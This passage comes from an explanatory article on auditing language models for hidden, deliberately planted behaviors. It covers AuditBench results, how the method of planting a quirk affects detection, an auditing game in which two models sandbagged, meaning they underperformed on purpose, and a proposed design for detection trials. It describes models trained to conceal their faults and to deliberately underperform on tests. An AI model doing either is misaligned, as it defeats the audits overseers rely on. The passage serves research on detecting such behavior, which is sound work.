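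AuditBench replaces the human teams with an investigating agent, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. Its 56 models combine 14 hidden behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A separate language model counts the attempt as a success if any guess is right. The agent makes 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

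| What the agent could use besides conversation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Opening words the model has to continue in its answer | 51.6% |

In the three successful conditions, a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts for the tool. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques were no better than conversation alone. Tools that read or alter the network's activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. So the most effective tools draw more behavior out of the model, and the agent finds the fault by examining that behavior, without any explanation from the tool.

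Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent found 51.3 percent of faults in models that learned their behavior from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession. It found 22.2 percent in models that learned from examples of the behavior and received the stronger training. In those models, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

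### Whether planted faults are too easy

The obvious objection is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples, which can leave conspicuous traces. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, that word may be active inside the network even when nothing in the conversation relates to it, so an investigator only has to look for whatever seems out of place. Natural faults usually depend on something in the conversation, and nothing stands out. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why tools that helped in auditing games did not help in CHIVE.

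In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They trained 61 small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a quirk that appears more often might be easier to find.

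Detection rates still varied widely with how the quirk was trained in. One of the more realistic methods worked the quirk into the original training data, in the stage where a model learns which of two answers people prefer, instead of adding it afterwards. Using an activation oracle, one of the three tools from the CHIVE study, investigators identified the quirk in 10.8 percent of attempts on these models, compared with an average of 41.1 percent over all the trained models. The researchers made 96 further models by training a clean model on the answers of one that had the quirk, and the average for these was 16.3 percent. Diluting the examples with unrelated data had no consistent effect, although many expected it to make a quirk harder to find.

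These were very small models with trivial quirks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how hard it would be to find a dangerous goal in a large model. But they show that a tool's success rate on one set of planted faults may not carry over to another, even when the faults look identical from the outside.

Planted faults can be harder to find than natural ones, as well as easier. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental fault might not have had that training. Researchers may also hide a fault better than ordinary training would. The success rate on planted faults is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the success rate investigators would have on natural faults.

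Goal misgeneralization avoids part of the problem. The CoinRun agent learned its wrong goal in ordinary training, and researchers can confirm the fault by moving the coin. Agents trained with the coin in random places can serve as sound agents for comparison. Researchers therefore know the answer without editing any agent after training.

### Designing a detection trial

AuditBench counts only correct detections. Every model in it has a planted behavior and the agent knows this, so an agent is not penalized for suspecting everything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included models without the fault being sought. One team prepared five language models. Two sandbagged, meaning they performed below their ability on certain tests. The other three did their best but could have harmless oddities. A second team had 160 hours of work to find out which models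 were sandbagging.

That team flagged all three sound models as faulty and caught only one of the two faulty ones. It classified one of the five correctly, whereas calling every model sound would have given three correct answers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it got two right. One team and five models are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and the first team was doing its best to fool the second. But counting only the hits would have shown that the investigators caught half of the faulty models, and would have left out the three false alarms.

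A trial of whether explanations help people detect wrong goals could work as follows:

1. Researchers train many agents by several methods, about half with a wrong goal and half without. Some of the sound agents have harmless oddities.
2. They confirm each fault by running the agent in conditions where it shows, and match how often it shows across training methods.
3. They randomly assign investigators to three groups. One receives explanations of the agent, one receives none, and one receives explanations that belong to a different agent. All three have the same recordings, the same time and the same chance to run the agent themselves.
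4. Investigators don't know how many agents are faulty or what the faults might be. For each agent they state how likely it is to have a wrong goal and describe that goal in their own words. Only then do they see a list of candidate goals.
5. Judges who don't know which group an answer came from decide whether the description is right.

The group with mismatched explanations shows whether any plausible text or picture would have had the same effect, for example by making people look more carefully. Asking for a description before showing the list separates investigators who can discover a goal from those who can only recognize it. Gyevnar and Towers suggest including some goals that seem irrational to people in such tests, which guards against participants assuming that an agent wants what they would want.

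A detection study has to report false alarms alongside hits. Suppose investigators with explanations flag 80 percent of the faulty agents and 60 percent of the sound ones, while those without explanations flag 50 and 20 percent. The explanations increased hits, but they also made investigators more suspicious overall and less able to tell faulty agents from sound ones, since the gap between the two rates shrank from 30 points to 20.

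False alarms matter even more when faults are rare. If 1 agent in 100 has a wrong goal, and investigators flag 80 percent of faulty agents and 10 percent of sound ones, only about 7 percent of the agents they flag are faulty. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work it takes to follow up an alarm.

The trial needs many agents as well as many people. If investigators raise no false alarms on 20 sound agents, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 percent, by the same formula that gives 2,995 states for a rare fault. Testing 200 participants on the same two agents would give precise results for those two but almost no evidence about others.

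Researchers could use the same trial to test the inference. They would measure the fidelity, simulation gain and counterfactual precision of each type of explanation, then check whether the types with higher scores also widen the gap between hits and false alarms. They would need perhaps a dozen types, including some that are accurate but badly presented and some that are misleading but have high fidelity, like the ones the law students saw.
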